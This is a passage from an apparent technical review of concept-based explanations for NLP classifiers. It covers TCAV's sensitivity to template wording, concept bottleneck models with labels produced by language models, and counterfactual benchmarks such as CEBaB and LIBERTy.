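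The largest change occurred in a language model that fills in missing words. With "[target] is [attribute]", the model associated about 22% of positive traits more strongly with men than with women. Replacing "is" with "was" raised the share to 67%, while replacing it with "can be described as" lowered it to 6%. This measure counts the traits with a score above 0, so if many scores are close to 0, a slight shift can move them all across 0.

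*The Tail Wagging the Dog* (Selvam, Dev and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such changes affect the comparison between models. One test used WinoGender, a set of sentences in which a model must decide whether a pronoun refers to, for example, an engineer or a client. The measure of bias is the percentage of sentence pairs for which the model's answer changes when "he" becomes "she". Selvam and colleagues replaced words with synonyms or added a clause such as "who just returned from the beach".

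| Version of the sentences | SpanBERT | UnifiedQA small | UnifiedQA base | UnifiedQA large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.8% | 5.8% | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Clause after the occupation | 4.5% | 5.5% | 14.8% | 23.5% |
| Clause after the other person | 10.3% | 8.0% | 15.0% | 15.8% |
| Synonyms | 7.9% | 7.5% | 17.9% | 15.8% |

The original percentages are out of 240 pairs, so SpanBERT's change from 5.8% to 7.9% with synonyms is only five pairs. The increase from 15.4% to 23.5% for the large version of UnifiedQA is harder to dismiss. It also makes the large version look more biased than the base version, whereas the base version looked slightly more biased on the original sentences.

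Selvam and colleagues also tested negation, using sentence pairs such as "The doctor bought a bagel" and "The man bought a bagel". The correct answer is always "neutral", because neither sentence implies or contradicts the other, even when both contain "did not buy". With negation, one older model's share of neutral answers fell from 41.6% to 13.4%, while a RoBERTa model's rose from 15.3% to 20.0%, so the older model went from giving more neutral answers than the RoBERTa model to giving fewer. Under the paper's definition, fewer neutral answers mean more bias, but Selvam and colleagues describe the older model's fall as a reduction in bias.

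### Newer models

The problem also affects large language models. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) asked eight of them whether they agreed with 200 stereotypes, wording each question five ways. In 17.1% of model-stereotype pairs, the five answers were not all the same. Some of this variation was random. Answers differed in 10.5% of cases across three wordings, compared with 6.3% when one wording was repeated three times.

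Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found an even smaller difference between a meaningful edit and a rewording. Changing the patient's gender in medical questions changed a model's answer in 14.9% of cases, but paraphrasing a sentence changed it in 14.1%. When they used paraphrases as the baseline to reexamine an earlier study of bias in medical decisions, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The same approach did detect gender bias in predicting people's occupations from their biographies, so a paraphrase baseline does not make every effect disappear.

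Some findings hold when the prompt is reworded. In *BanglaBBQ* (2026), the bias score of GPT-4.1-mini in English ranged from 0.264 to 0.475 across three prompts, but all the models' scores stayed positive under every wording. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) retested the geographic biases of two commercial models with four variants of its prompt and found that neither model looked less biased only under the original wording. By contrast, *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) found gender bias in BERT-large with one type of template and none with another. The existence of a bias seems to be more robust to rewording than its size or the ranking of models, but it can also depend on the template.

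Minimal templates may be especially sensitive to wording. *Say It Another Way* (2025) reports that paraphrasing changed models' accuracy more when the text did not contain enough information to answer the question. A template such as "They are terrible" leaves out that information by design.

### What carries over to concept vectors

These studies tested model outputs, except for Hai and Li's work on probes. None of them computed a CAV for sentiment, so their percentages do not measure how much a TCAV score would change with the wording.

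The mechanism does carry over, at least approximately. Under the linear approximation used earlier for averaged CAVs, the derivative follows the average logit of the concept examples. For two frames A and B, this gives

S_B − S_A = (average logit in frame B) − (average logit in frame A).

A rewording that lowers the average logit by 1 would therefore lower the derivative by 1. The TCAV score would not change if the derivative fell from 3 to 2, but it would drop from 1 to 0 if the derivative fell from 0.5 to −0.5 for every input text. Using more adjectives would not help, because the frame affects all of them.

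The finding that very negative adjectives raise the toxicity logit is probably less fragile than the bias results, because replacing a neutral adjective with "terrible" affects a toxicity classifier much more than replacing "he" with "she" usually affects a sentiment model. The comparisons between groups are more fragile because, like the bias tests, they depend on differences between template scores. For example, the low score for negative statements about disabled people comes from a single construction.

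### A test with three frames

Nejadgholi and colleagues could answer much of this criticism by adding frames, since a script can easily fill three instead of one. For example, a researcher could put 100 very negative and 100 neutral adjectives into each of the frames below, producing 600 sentences. For each frame, the researcher would average the representations of the very negative sentences and, separately, those of the neutral sentences, then compute the derivative along each average for the same 1,000 tweets. The numbers here are invented, and every tweet has the same derivative to keep the example simple.

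| Frame | Very negative | Neutral | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are [word]. | 2.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| They can be described as [word]. | −0.5 | −3.5 | 3.0 |
| I think that they are [word]. | −0.8 | −1.0 | 0.2 |

Comparison with the neutral sentences shows that "can be described as" lowers the derivative by 2.5 for every kind of adjective, but that sentiment has the same effect there as in "They are". The plain averages for very negative adjectives don't separate these two effects, so they would give TCAV scores of 1, 0 and 0, as if the classifier responded to negative sentiment only in "They are".

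The disagreement with "I think that" is real. The classifier would hardly distinguish very negative from neutral adjectives in a sentence presented as an opinion, so the researcher should claim only that it responds to negative adjectives in direct statements. A TCAV score computed from the differences would miss this, because 0.2 is positive and all three frames would score 1. The researcher therefore also has to report the size of the difference.

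If the last difference were 2.7 instead of 0.2, the frames would give similar results, and the finding would not depend on the researcher's choice among these wordings. The researcher could also judge other differences against the remaining variation, similar to the paraphrase baseline of Yang and colleagues. If rewording alone changes the difference by 0.3, a gap of 0.2 between two groups means little, but a gap of 2 would be worth investigating.

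Treating each frame as one observation shows how uncertain the result is. The differences 3.0, 3.0 and 0.2 have a mean of 2.1 and give t ≈ 2.2, well below the 4.3 that a two-sided test at the 5% level requires with three observations. Replacing 0.2 with 2.7 raises t to about 29. The test is only a rough guide because three frames chosen by hand are not a random sample of English sentences, but it is more informative than a p-value from hundreds of CAVs that all use one frame.

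A fixed number of examples also gives a more accurate estimate when they are spread across many templates. Gan and colleagues compared ways of using 200 responses to estimate a model's average bias over a large set of prompts. The estimate was off by an average of 10.6 percentage points when they used a single template, but by 1.9 when they sampled randomly from all the templates. Their templates also differed in task and in the role they assigned to the model, so rewording a single sentence would probably bring a smaller gain.

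Agreement is only desirable between frames with the same meaning. If "They are not [word]" also gave a difference of 3.0, the classifier would be reacting to the adjective regardless of the negation. Agreement between the three frames also wouldn't separate "oppressed" from "disgusting", since all three use the same list.

All three frames are also short. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) shows how much this kind of distance can affect outputs. It tested reward models, which score chatbot answers, with templates it describes as far from the chat data these models learn from. On one set of moral questions, five models scored between 0.417 and 0.585 with one template and between 0.693 and 0.787 with another.

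A researcher could bring a concept closer to real text by appending "They are terrible" to one copy of a comment and a neutral counterpart to another, subtracting one representation from the other, and averaging the differences over many comments and adjectives. The comment itself would largely cancel out, while the sentiment would appear in a text of ordinary length. A language model could generate more varied sentences, but the researcher would have less control over what else they express.

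## Concepts written or labelled by a language model

Nejadgholi and colleagues had to sort about 1,200 tweets by hand to obtain examples of implicit abuse for their 2022 study. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (2023) instead used ChatGPT, prompted with an instruction and five worked examples, to label the concepts in text-classification datasets. Adding a concept this way requires a new prompt and some computing time rather than another round of annotation.

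Researchers use language models here in three ways. A model can propose a list of concepts for a task, but may leave out the one that matters. It can label existing texts for a chosen concept, but may mislabel them. It can also write new texts that express the concept, but these may differ from what people write.

### Classifiers that predict from concepts

Much of this work builds concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced for images in 2020. Such a model first computes a score for each concept and then predicts the label from these scores alone, usually with a linear layer:

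zₖ = wₖ₁c₁ + wₖ₂c₂ + … + wₖₘcₘ + bₖ.

Here cⱼ is the score of concept j, wₖⱼ is its weight for label k, and zₖ is the logit. The weights explain the model as a whole, and the scores for one text explain a single prediction.

TCAV, by contrast, examines a finished classifier. The last layer of a bottleneck model receives only the concept scores, so there is no need to test whether it uses them. But the scores can carry more information than their names suggest, a problem known as leakage. Suppose a model gives "mentions money" a score of 0.9 for business articles and 0.7 for sports articles about transfer fees. The last layer can then use the difference to tell business from sport, although both kinds of article mention money.

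### Text Bottleneck Models

Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, had GPT-4 both propose the concepts and label the texts. Their Text Bottleneck Model (TBM) starts with no concepts. In each of 30 rounds, GPT-4 receives training texts for which the current model predicts incorrectly and proposes a concept that would tell them apart. For example, if two restaurant reviews both praise the food and atmosphere but one gives only three stars because the menu is limited, the new concept would be "Menu Variety".

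GPT-4 also writes a question about the concept and a guide to the possible answers. It then answers the question for every text, and the answers become scores of +1, −1 or 0. The algorithm keeps the concept only if it improves predictions on a sample of training texts by at least a set margin.

On three sentiment datasets, TBM's accuracy averaged 89.6%, compared with 90.0% for a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4 with up to ten examples in the prompt. On six other tasks, such as detecting fake news and classifying patents, TBM averaged 74.5% and the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 averaged 82.3%. Most of the test sets had only 250 texts, so a difference of a few points on one dataset could be due to chance.

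Three of the paper's authors judged the quality of the concepts on six datasets. They found 25% redundant and 15% leaky, meaning the concept amounts to the task. One of the most important concepts for restaurant reviews was "Customer Recommendation", which seems close to the star rating the model was supposed to predict.

Ludan and colleagues also asked crowd workers to answer the concept questions. For the median concept in the restaurant reviews, GPT-4 gave the same answer as people 89% of the time. For fake news, the median was 55%, partly because of concepts such as "Fact Checking", which GPT-4 labelled without access to any outside source.

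*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* objects that TBM's step from text to concept score remains a black box. A user can see that "Menu Variety" lowered a rating and can read the passage GPT-4 quoted in support, but cannot see how GPT-4 reached its answer. TBM is also expensive to run, because the number of requests for each new text grows with the number of concepts.

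### CT-CBM: from topics to a concept layer

*Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) starts from a trained classifier. Its method, CT-CBM, keeps the classifier's encoder f but replaces the final layers with a concept layer and a linear layer. CT-CBM uses a language model only to prepare the training data, so classifying a new text requires no prompt.

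A small language model, Gemma-2-9B, lists the main topics of each text. An algorithm groups similar topics, such as "demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature", and Gemma names each group, in this case "supernatural entities". Each group is a concept, and a text contains the concept if one of the text's topics is in the group. This takes one request per text, or 4,000 requests for 4,000 news articles. Asking about each of 41 concepts separately for every article would take 164,000.

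CT-CBM then computes a CAV for each concept as a difference of means. It ranks the concepts by the product of two scores, importance and identifiability. Importance measures how strongly the classifier's output depends on the CAV's direction, and identifiability measures how well the direction detects the concept. To compute identifiability, CT-CBM predicts that a text contains the concept if the dot product f(x) · v is above the median, and compares these predictions with Gemma's labels using F1.

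The median rule favours common concepts. It always predicts the concept for about half of the texts, so if only a share p of them contain it, with p no more than 0.5, precision is at most 2p. Even with perfect recall,

F1 ≤ 4p / (2p + 1).

A concept that occurs in half of the texts can reach 1, but one that occurs in 10% only 0.33. In a toxicity classifier, a rare concept such as mentions of a small religious group would therefore have a low maximum, however clearly the encoder represents it.

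Bhan and colleagues train two versions of the model each time they add a concept to the list. One predicts from the concepts alone, while the other also has a residual layer that passes information directly from the representation to the label. When the concept-only version reaches 95% of the other's performance, they treat the list as complete and discard the residual layer. The completeness formula of Yeh and colleagues is a stricter test here because it compares the concepts with the original classifier. On medical abstracts, CT-CBM was only 56.7% accurate even though its list counted as complete, while the original BERT classifier was 62.7% accurate.

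### Results against C³M and CB-LLM

Bhan and colleagues compared CT-CBM with two earlier bottleneck models. One of them, C³M, adds concepts from ChatGPT to ones that people have labelled, and labels every text for every concept. For the comparison, Gemma-2-9B did this labelling instead of ChatGPT.

CB-LLM, from *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), takes its concepts from ChatGPT but scores them with a cheaper embedding model, which measures how similar a text is to a concept. CB-LLM then sets the score to 0 if it is negative or if the concept and the text belong to different classes. If "large sums of money" is a business concept, for example, a sports article about a record transfer fee gets a 0 for it, even though the article is about a large sum of money. The concept scores therefore already include information about the class that the classifier has to predict.

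The table shows the results for BERT classifiers, in percent. Concept F1 measures how well each model detects the concepts in its own list.

| Dataset | Accuracy: original | C³M | CB-LLM | CT-CBM | Concept F1: C³M | CB-LLM | CT-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 91.0 | 90.1 | 90.0 | 90.6 | 68.8 | 56.0 | 74.5 |
| DBpedia | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 79.5 | 56.0 | 92.9 |
| Legal clauses | 95.6 | 97.0 | 95.1 | 96.1 | 64.7 | 47.7 | 80.2 |
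| Medical abstracts | 62.7 | 56.7 | 57.9 | 56.7 | 53.5 | 29.2 | 62.3 |
| Film genres | 91.7 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 92.7 | 68.7 | 29.8 | 84.5 |

The accuracies are similar, but CT-CBM detects its concepts with a higher F1 and uses only 12 to 18 of them, which makes its list easier to read than the other two models' lists of 41 to 78. The F1 comparison is less fair, because CT-CBM selects concepts partly for being easy to detect, while the other models are scored on their full lists. When Bhan and colleagues replaced the importance score with random numbers, F1 fell to 78.6 on DBpedia and 71.9 on film genres, but hardly changed on AG News (73.9). Using TCAV as the importance score gave a lower F1 on AG News (70.1) than random numbers did.

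The table also leaves out the results with CT-CBM's own topic labels, which take fewer requests to produce. Both C³M and CT-CBM used labels from a procedure that makes one request per text and concept. With its own topic labels, CT-CBM's F1 was 81.1 on DBpedia but only 52.1 on AG News and 50.4 on film genres. A likely reason is that Gemma lists only the main topics, so many texts contain a concept without having the label. The reference labels came from Gemma in every case, so F1 measures agreement with Gemma and not with people.

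A developer who wants to audit an existing classifier should be careful with such a conversion, because the converted model's weights explain its new final layers, not the ones they replaced. Converting a classifier built on Gemma-2-2B raised its accuracy on AG News from 85.7% to 91.1%, so the new model must disagree with the original on at least 5.4% of the articles.

### How wrong the labels are

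*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) compared newer models' labels with those of experts. Three experts had labelled 2,000 sentences from company reports and news for each of three concepts: environmental, social and governance issues. The researchers asked four language models a yes-or-no question about each concept and tested the answers on 500 sentences. Accuracy was 86–93% for environmental issues, 80–84% for social issues and 76–84% for governance.

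A simple classifier trained on the experts' labels, using only word and word-pair frequencies, reached 86.5% accuracy for social issues and 85.6% for governance. It was more accurate than all four language models on these two harder concepts, although Hazenoot and colleagues tested it by cross-validation on all 2,000 sentences rather than on the 500 used to test the language models.

Part of the problem is where a model sets its threshold. For social issues, Qwen-3-8B's answers had an AUC of 0.94, about the same as the simple classifier's, but an accuracy of only 84%, because it ranked the sentences well but set the threshold in the wrong place. In *Concept Induction* (2024), a language model agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, and many of its false positives also seemed to come from a different threshold. A small set of human labels could correct the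 threshold.

How much the errors matter for a CAV depends on whether they are random. Let μ₁ be the mean representation of texts that contain the concept and μ₀ that of texts that don't. Suppose a share a of the texts labelled "present" lack the concept, and a share b of those labelled "absent" contain it. If the errors are random, the difference of means becomes

[(1 − a)μ₁ + aμ₀] − [(1 − b)μ₀ + bμ₁] = (1 − a − b)(μ₁ − μ₀).

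With 20% random errors on each side, the CAV is 0.6 times as long but points in the same direction, so the TCAV score stays the same apart from sampling noise. Systematic errors change the direction. If a model labels every sentence containing the word "green" as environmental, including sentences about traffic lights, the CAV will partly represent the colour.

*Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* ran ChatGPT twice and kept only the labels on which both runs agreed. This removes many random errors, but a model that always misreads "green" will produce the same wrong label in both runs, and that label will be kept. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives less reliable labels less influence during training, which can help only if the model is less certain about the labels it gets wrong.

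### Sentences written to define a vector

Recent studies also compute concept vectors from model-written sentences, mostly inside large language models rather than text classifiers. Some use very few sentences. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) computed the vector for each abstract concept by taking a difference of means between 20 sentences that express it and 20 that express a contrasting one. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) also took a difference of means, but used ten sentences of each kind, written by GPT-4.1-mini, and its automatic check only counted the sentences.

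*Steering by Influence* (2026) tries to vary only the concept. Claude Sonnet 5 writes a beginning and two endings, one that expresses the concept and one that doesn't. Because both versions share the beginning, its content largely cancels out when the researchers subtract one from the other.

*What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) has the most carefully checked examples, with between 8,296 and 15,350 texts for each of four concepts: ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. The researchers took one to three sentences at a time from old books and had GPT-4o write two new texts with the same structure, one with the concept and one without. GPT-4o then labelled all the results again, and the researchers kept only pairs with opposite labels. They refined the labelling prompt until it was over 90% accurate on at least 360 texts that students had labelled by hand.

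Linear probes on Llama-3-8B then detected ambition in new examples with about 91% accuracy. Accuracy was still 87% when Abdelwahab and colleagues averaged the model's word vectors from before its first layer, which ignore word order and context, so the words alone identify most of the ambitious examples. A language model can vary its wording far more than a template, but it may still express a concept mainly through typical words.

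The researchers acknowledge that the test examples also came from the same generator and prompt as the training examples. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) avoids this by testing its probes on separate evaluation sets. Four language models each wrote sets of 600 texts per prompt for three concepts. Probes trained on the evaluation data reached an AUC of at least 0.98, so any lower result with generated texts is due to those texts and not the probe. The main conclusion is that how much of the real variety the texts cover matters more than how difficult they are.

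*CG-Probes* (2026) computes safety ratings for cancer patients' questions and compares them with clinicians' ratings. Some grades were very rare in real logs, so a language model produced examples by rewriting real questions. On two of the three rating scales, the resulting directions agreed with clinicians with a weighted kappa of 0.65 and 0.81, compared with 0.78 and 0.96 between clinicians. On the third scale, all the training examples were real, but a single direction reached only 0.49, compared with 0.82 between clinicians. Even real examples may not produce a good vector if the concept does not lie in one direction.

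None of these studies computed TCAV scores for the same text classifier from both generated and human examples, so how much the scores would differ is still unknown.

### Stereotypes and shared blind spots

The two texts in a pair can differ in more than the intended concept. In one example pair from Abdelwahab and colleagues, the text with ambition describes Jake, who wants a million followers, and the text without it describes Sarah, who wants her followers to see something. One pair does not establish a pattern, but if GPT-4o often gave the ambitious role to a man, the vector for ambition would partly represent gender. Using the same name in both texts would prevent this, but keeping the sentence structure constant does not.

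Circularity is harder to notice. Suppose a company trained its toxicity classifier on labels from the same language model that now writes the examples of condescension. If the language model does not classify "You are so smart for a woman" as condescending, the classifier will have learned to treat such remarks as non-toxic, and the concept examples won't include any. The concept could then get a high TCAV score even though both models miss the same kind of insult. A weaker form of the problem may arise when the two models were trained on much of the same web text.

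Bhan and colleagues' results allow a rough check for circularity, because Gemma labelled the concepts for both BERT and a smaller Gemma model. The Gemma classifier had a higher concept F1 than BERT on AG News (83.9 against 74.5) and DBpedia (99.5 against 92.9), but a lower one on film genres (74.7 against 84.5). These results show no clear sign of circularity, and the Gemma classifier is also much larger than BERT.

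### Condescension defined three ways

Condescension is a useful test case because no single word has to express it. The examples in the table are invented.

| Source | Concept examples | What else they share |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | "It's called supply and demand. Look it up." / "Maybe read the article first, dear." | Online arguments, impatience, often politics |
| Template | "They are condescending." / "They are smug." | The writer accuses others of condescension |
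| Language model | "Oh sweetie, budgets are tricky, so let me explain this slowly." / "How adorable that you tried to fix it yourself!" | Stock phrases, familiar scenes, perhaps mostly women as targets |

The template fails because a toxicity classifier might react to "They are smug" just as an insult. The other two sets contain condescending remarks. The human set is closer to the text the classifier will be used on, but its examples differ from ordinary comments in many ways besides condescension.

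The generated set has an advantage here because the language model can write a matching sentence for each example, such as "Budgets are tricky, so let me explain this step by step", which largely cancels out the effect of the subject. The developer should also ask for condescension towards men, experts and strangers, and for texts that only report it, such as "He told me not to worry my pretty little head", to use as examples without the concept.

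Two or three people could check the generated texts by labelling them without knowing which were meant to be condescending. As with templates, researchers can then train a linear classifier on the generated texts and test it on a few hundred labelled real comments. If the classifier does poorly, the CAV probably represents the generator's stock phrases.

Finding those real comments takes the most work, but a language model can help. Suppose that 100 of 5,000 comments are condescending, and that the model flags 80 of these along with 10% of the rest. People then have to read 570 comments instead of 5,000. The 20 that the model misses are probably the subtlest, and they are slow to find because a random sample of 300 unflagged comments would contain only one or two on average.

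## Checking concept explanations against edited texts

Labelled comments can show whether a CAV detects condescension, but not whether the classifier reacts to condescension as strongly as the concept score suggests. Researchers can check this by editing the concept in a real text, leaving everything else unchanged, and running the classifier on both versions. The edited version is called a counterfactual, meaning what the writer would have written if only the concept had been different. The difference between the two outputs is the concept's causal effect on the classifier for that text.

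### One review, three measurements

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, a benchmark of restaurant reviews, illustrate the idea with "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", which has an overall rating of four stars. Changing only the food gives "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter", with two stars. Suppose a classifier gives the two versions these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

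| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent lobster | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Terrible lobster | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Effect | +0.15 | +0.35 | +0.05 | −0.37 | −0.18 |

The last row is the individual causal concept effect, N(x′) − N(x), where N(x) and N(x′) are the lists of probabilities for the original and edited texts. Averaging it over many reviews gives the concept's average effect.

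A TCAV score for food would instead give the share of reviews whose four-star logit rises along the food CAV, however small the rise. Even for this one review, the derivative describes the effect of a tiny step in representation space, whereas replacing "excellent" with "terrible" is a large step.

Comparing the average prediction for reviews that praise the food with the average for reviews that criticise it gives a correlation. The difference between the averages includes the effects of whatever else tends to go with good food. In CEBaB, changing the food from negative to positive raised a BERT classifier's predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, and making the same change to the service raised it by 1.42. Suppose 80% of reviews that praise the food also praise the service, 30% of those that criticise the food praise the service, and all the others criticise the service. If the two effects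 add up, the difference between the averages would be 1.90 + 0.5 × 1.42 = 2.61 stars, over a third more than the effect of food alone.

### Editing 2,299 reviews

Abraham and colleagues started with 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants from the booking site OpenTable. They gave crowdworkers a review and a goal, such as making the opinion of the food negative or hiding the opinion of the service, and asked them to keep everything else the same. The goals covered four aspects (food, service, ambiance and noise), each of which could be positive, negative or unknown. The originals and edits together came to 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled the aspects in each text, and five rated the whole review from one to five stars. At 25 cents each, the roughly 12,800 edits cost about $3,200, not counting the labels and ratings.

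For 99% of the edits, the majority label for the aspect matched the goal, but an edit can also change other things. One edit in the dataset changed "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" to "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" According to the labels, this only removed a negative opinion of the ambiance, but the rating went from one star to five because the edit reversed the whole verdict. Different people also edit differently. In 176 cases, two edits had the same original and the same goal, and the ratings in most of these pairs differed by at most one star.

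The edits also let us compare people's ratings with the classifier's predictions. The table shows the average change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive.

| Aspect | People's ratings | BERT classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues think the two are well aligned, although the classifier seems to overrate service and ambiance. I would be careful with that reading too.

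The averages for different changes come from different sets of reviews, so the averages for two successive changes do not sum to the average for the full change. In people's ratings, going from negative to unknown service adds 0.91 stars and going from unknown to positive adds 0.53. These sum to 1.44, while the average for going directly from negative to positive is 0.98. The sum is almost the same as the classifier's 1.42.

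### How the benchmark measures error

An explanation method has to predict the effect of an edit without seeing the edited text. Its error is the average distance between the predicted and the observed effect. Abraham and colleagues use three distances. Cosine distance compares only the directions of the two effects, and is 0 for the same direction, 1 for unrelated directions and 2 for opposite ones. The norm difference compares only their sizes. L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, depends on both. For the lobster review, whose effect has a length of 0.56, three possible predictions would give these errors:

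| Prediction | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the true effect | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| The exact opposite | 2 | 1.13 | 0 |
| No effect at all | undefined | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The simple baseline looks for another review whose aspects match those of the edited version. For the lobster review, it would need one with bad food, good ambiance, bad service and no opinion on noise. It then takes the classifier's output for the matching review and subtracts the classifier's output for the original. The baseline needs a second model to predict the aspect labels, but not access to the classifier's layers.

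CONEXP is the correlation described above. S-Learner fits a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's output from the aspect labels, then changes one label. INLP repeatedly finds directions that reveal a concept and erases them from the representation. The table gives the errors for a five-class RoBERTa classifier; lower is better. The errors for BERT are all within 0.08 of these.

| Method | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference |
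|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Simple baseline | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| CONEXP | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| S-Learner | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| INLP | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| CausaLM | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| TCAV | 1.01 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.06 | 1.24 | 0.61 |

Only S-Learner and INLP beat the baseline on any of the three distances. TCAV and ConceptSHAP predict the direction of an effect no better than random guessing.

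### Why TCAV did so badly

The benchmark needs a prediction for each review and each class, so Abraham and colleagues replaced the TCAV score with the directional derivative itself, squeezed into the range from −1 to 1. More importantly, they changed the concept examples, training the food CAV to separate reviews that express any opinion of the food, good or bad, from reviews that express none. "Excellent lobster" and "terrible lobster" are therefore both examples of the concept, and the CAV is not trained to distinguish praise from criticism.

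The method is also not given the direction of the edit. If the gradients for two versions of a review are similar, it makes the same prediction for changing good food to bad as for changing bad food to good. The true effects are opposite, so a cosine distance of 0.7 for one edit means 1.3 for the other, and the average is 1. This design should therefore produce a value close to the observed 1.01, whatever the classifier has learned.

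TCAV's L2 distance and norm difference are almost equal, at 0.85 and 0.83, as happens when a method predicts almost no effect (see the last row of the lobster example). These published averages suggest that TCAV usually predicts little effect. That would also explain why it did well on a two-class version of the task, where most edits change the output little and predicting no effect is usually nearly right. Abraham and colleagues say the two-class result needs more analysis.

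A fairer test would train the CAV to separate positive from negative opinions of the food and reverse its sign when an edit makes the food worse. INLP only estimates the effect of removing a concept, but removing praise lowers the rating and removing criticism raises it, so the original opinion is usually enough for INLP to predict the right direction, even when an edit reverses that opinion.

ConceptSHAP's result has a similar limitation, because Abraham and colleagues gave it the same four labelled CAVs instead of letting it search for concepts. We can therefore learn little about automatic discovery from its errors. They also report a completeness above 0.9 for these four concepts on every model. The directions were trained only to show *whether* a review gives an opinion, yet they were nearly enough to recover the star ratings, so they must also carry information about whether the opinion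 is good. High completeness is therefore weak evidence that a concept vector represents the concept it is named after.

Finally, the benchmark scores predictions for individual reviews, whereas TCAV was meant to answer questions about a whole class. Abraham and colleagues did not test whether TCAV correctly ranks the concept of food above that of noise, a test closer to how the template studies used it.

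### Three kinds of concept in CausaLM

Feder, Oved and colleagues had earlier tried to estimate causal effects without edited texts. *CausaLM* (2020) trains a second version of the language model whose representations no longer reveal the concept. During training, an added network predicts the concept, and the encoder changes until those predictions fail. Another training task can preserve information about a related concept. The estimated effect is the difference in output between a classifier built on the new representations and the original classifier.

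The experiments include concepts from three sources:

| Concept | How the study defines it | Edited text for checking the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | Automatic word-class tags | The same text without its adjectives |
| Gender and race | Sentence templates | The same sentence about someone of another gender or race |
| Topics | LDA | None |

The concepts, data and classifiers differ from one experiment to the next, so the results don't provide the comparison of concept sources that the field lacks. If the estimate for gender was more accurate than the one for adjectives, the reason could be the template, the concept or the classifier.

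The experiments show that the source of a concept affects how well anyone can check its explanation. A template makes editing easy, because changing the word in the slot leaves the rest of the sentence intact. Deleting adjectives is cruder because it turns "The film was terrible" into "The film was", so part of the effect may come from the broken sentence. It also removes "wonderful" along with "terrible", and their effects can cancel out. Topics take the least human work to define, but there are no edited texts to check their estimates against, because it is hard to say what a review would look like with less of a topic and everything else unchanged.

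In CEBaB, CausaLM did better than random guesses on direction (0.77) but not on size (0.74 against 0.72). Like INLP, it can only estimate the effect of removing a concept. It also trains a new model, so part of the difference it measures may come from the retraining. Abraham and colleagues suspect that INLP did better because it works directly with the original classifier.

### Letting a language model do the editing

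Human editing is slow, and a language model can now do much of it. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023), Gat and colleagues prompt a model to change one concept in a text while keeping related concepts the same. They report excellent results, but each explanation requires a new request to the model. Editing each of four concepts once in 10,000 comments would take 40,000 requests. Their second method avoids these requests by using the language model only during training, to learn a representation space where texts are close together if they could serve as each other's counterfactuals. The method then looks up a match among existing texts, much as CEBaB's baseline does.

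If the rewrites are good, a developer can measure the effect without a CAV by running the classifier on both versions. The hard part is producing good rewrites. A model asked to make a comment less condescending may also make it longer, more polite or more formal, and the measured effect will include any effect those changes have on the classifier's output. People should therefore label a sample of the edits, as crowdworkers did for CEBaB.

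*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) uses approximate counterfactuals in another way. It trains a second model to imitate the classifier's outputs on both original and edited texts, so that the second model can predict the effect of an edit. The methods in the original CEBaB comparison, including TCAV, did not use the edited training texts.

### A benchmark with known causes

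Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, object that CEBaB's reviews are short and simple and cover only four concepts, and that its human edits only approximate the true counterfactuals. Their benchmark covers disease detection, CV screening and workplace violence prediction. For each task, they specify which concepts influence which others and write an equation, with random noise, for each concept's value. A language model then turns the values into a text, guided by a template taken from real writing and a description of the supposed author.

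To make a counterfactual, Toker and colleagues change one concept, recalculate every concept that depends on it with the same noise, and have the model write the text again. They set the model to choose its most probable words so that the wording is not random. The counterfactuals are exact under the rules of this artificial process, but Toker and colleagues call them "silver" rather than gold because both the process and the texts are synthetic.

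The effect they measure also differs from CEBaB's. If education influences work experience in the equations, changing an applicant's education also changes their experience, and the measured effect on a screening classifier includes both changes. This effect is useful for finding out how a different education would have changed the decision, but not for a developer who wants to know whether the classifier reacts to a mention of a degree when the rest of the CV stays the same.

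LIBERTy adds a measure called order-faithfulness, which suits concept scores better than a distance does. Suppose criticising the food lowers the four-star probability by 0.37 and criticising the noise lowers it by 0.05. An explanation that scores these changes −6 and −1 has the wrong scale but the right order, so it counts as correct. Order-faithfulness is the share of such comparisons that the explanation gets right, over all pairs of changes and all classes. Random scores would get about half of them right.

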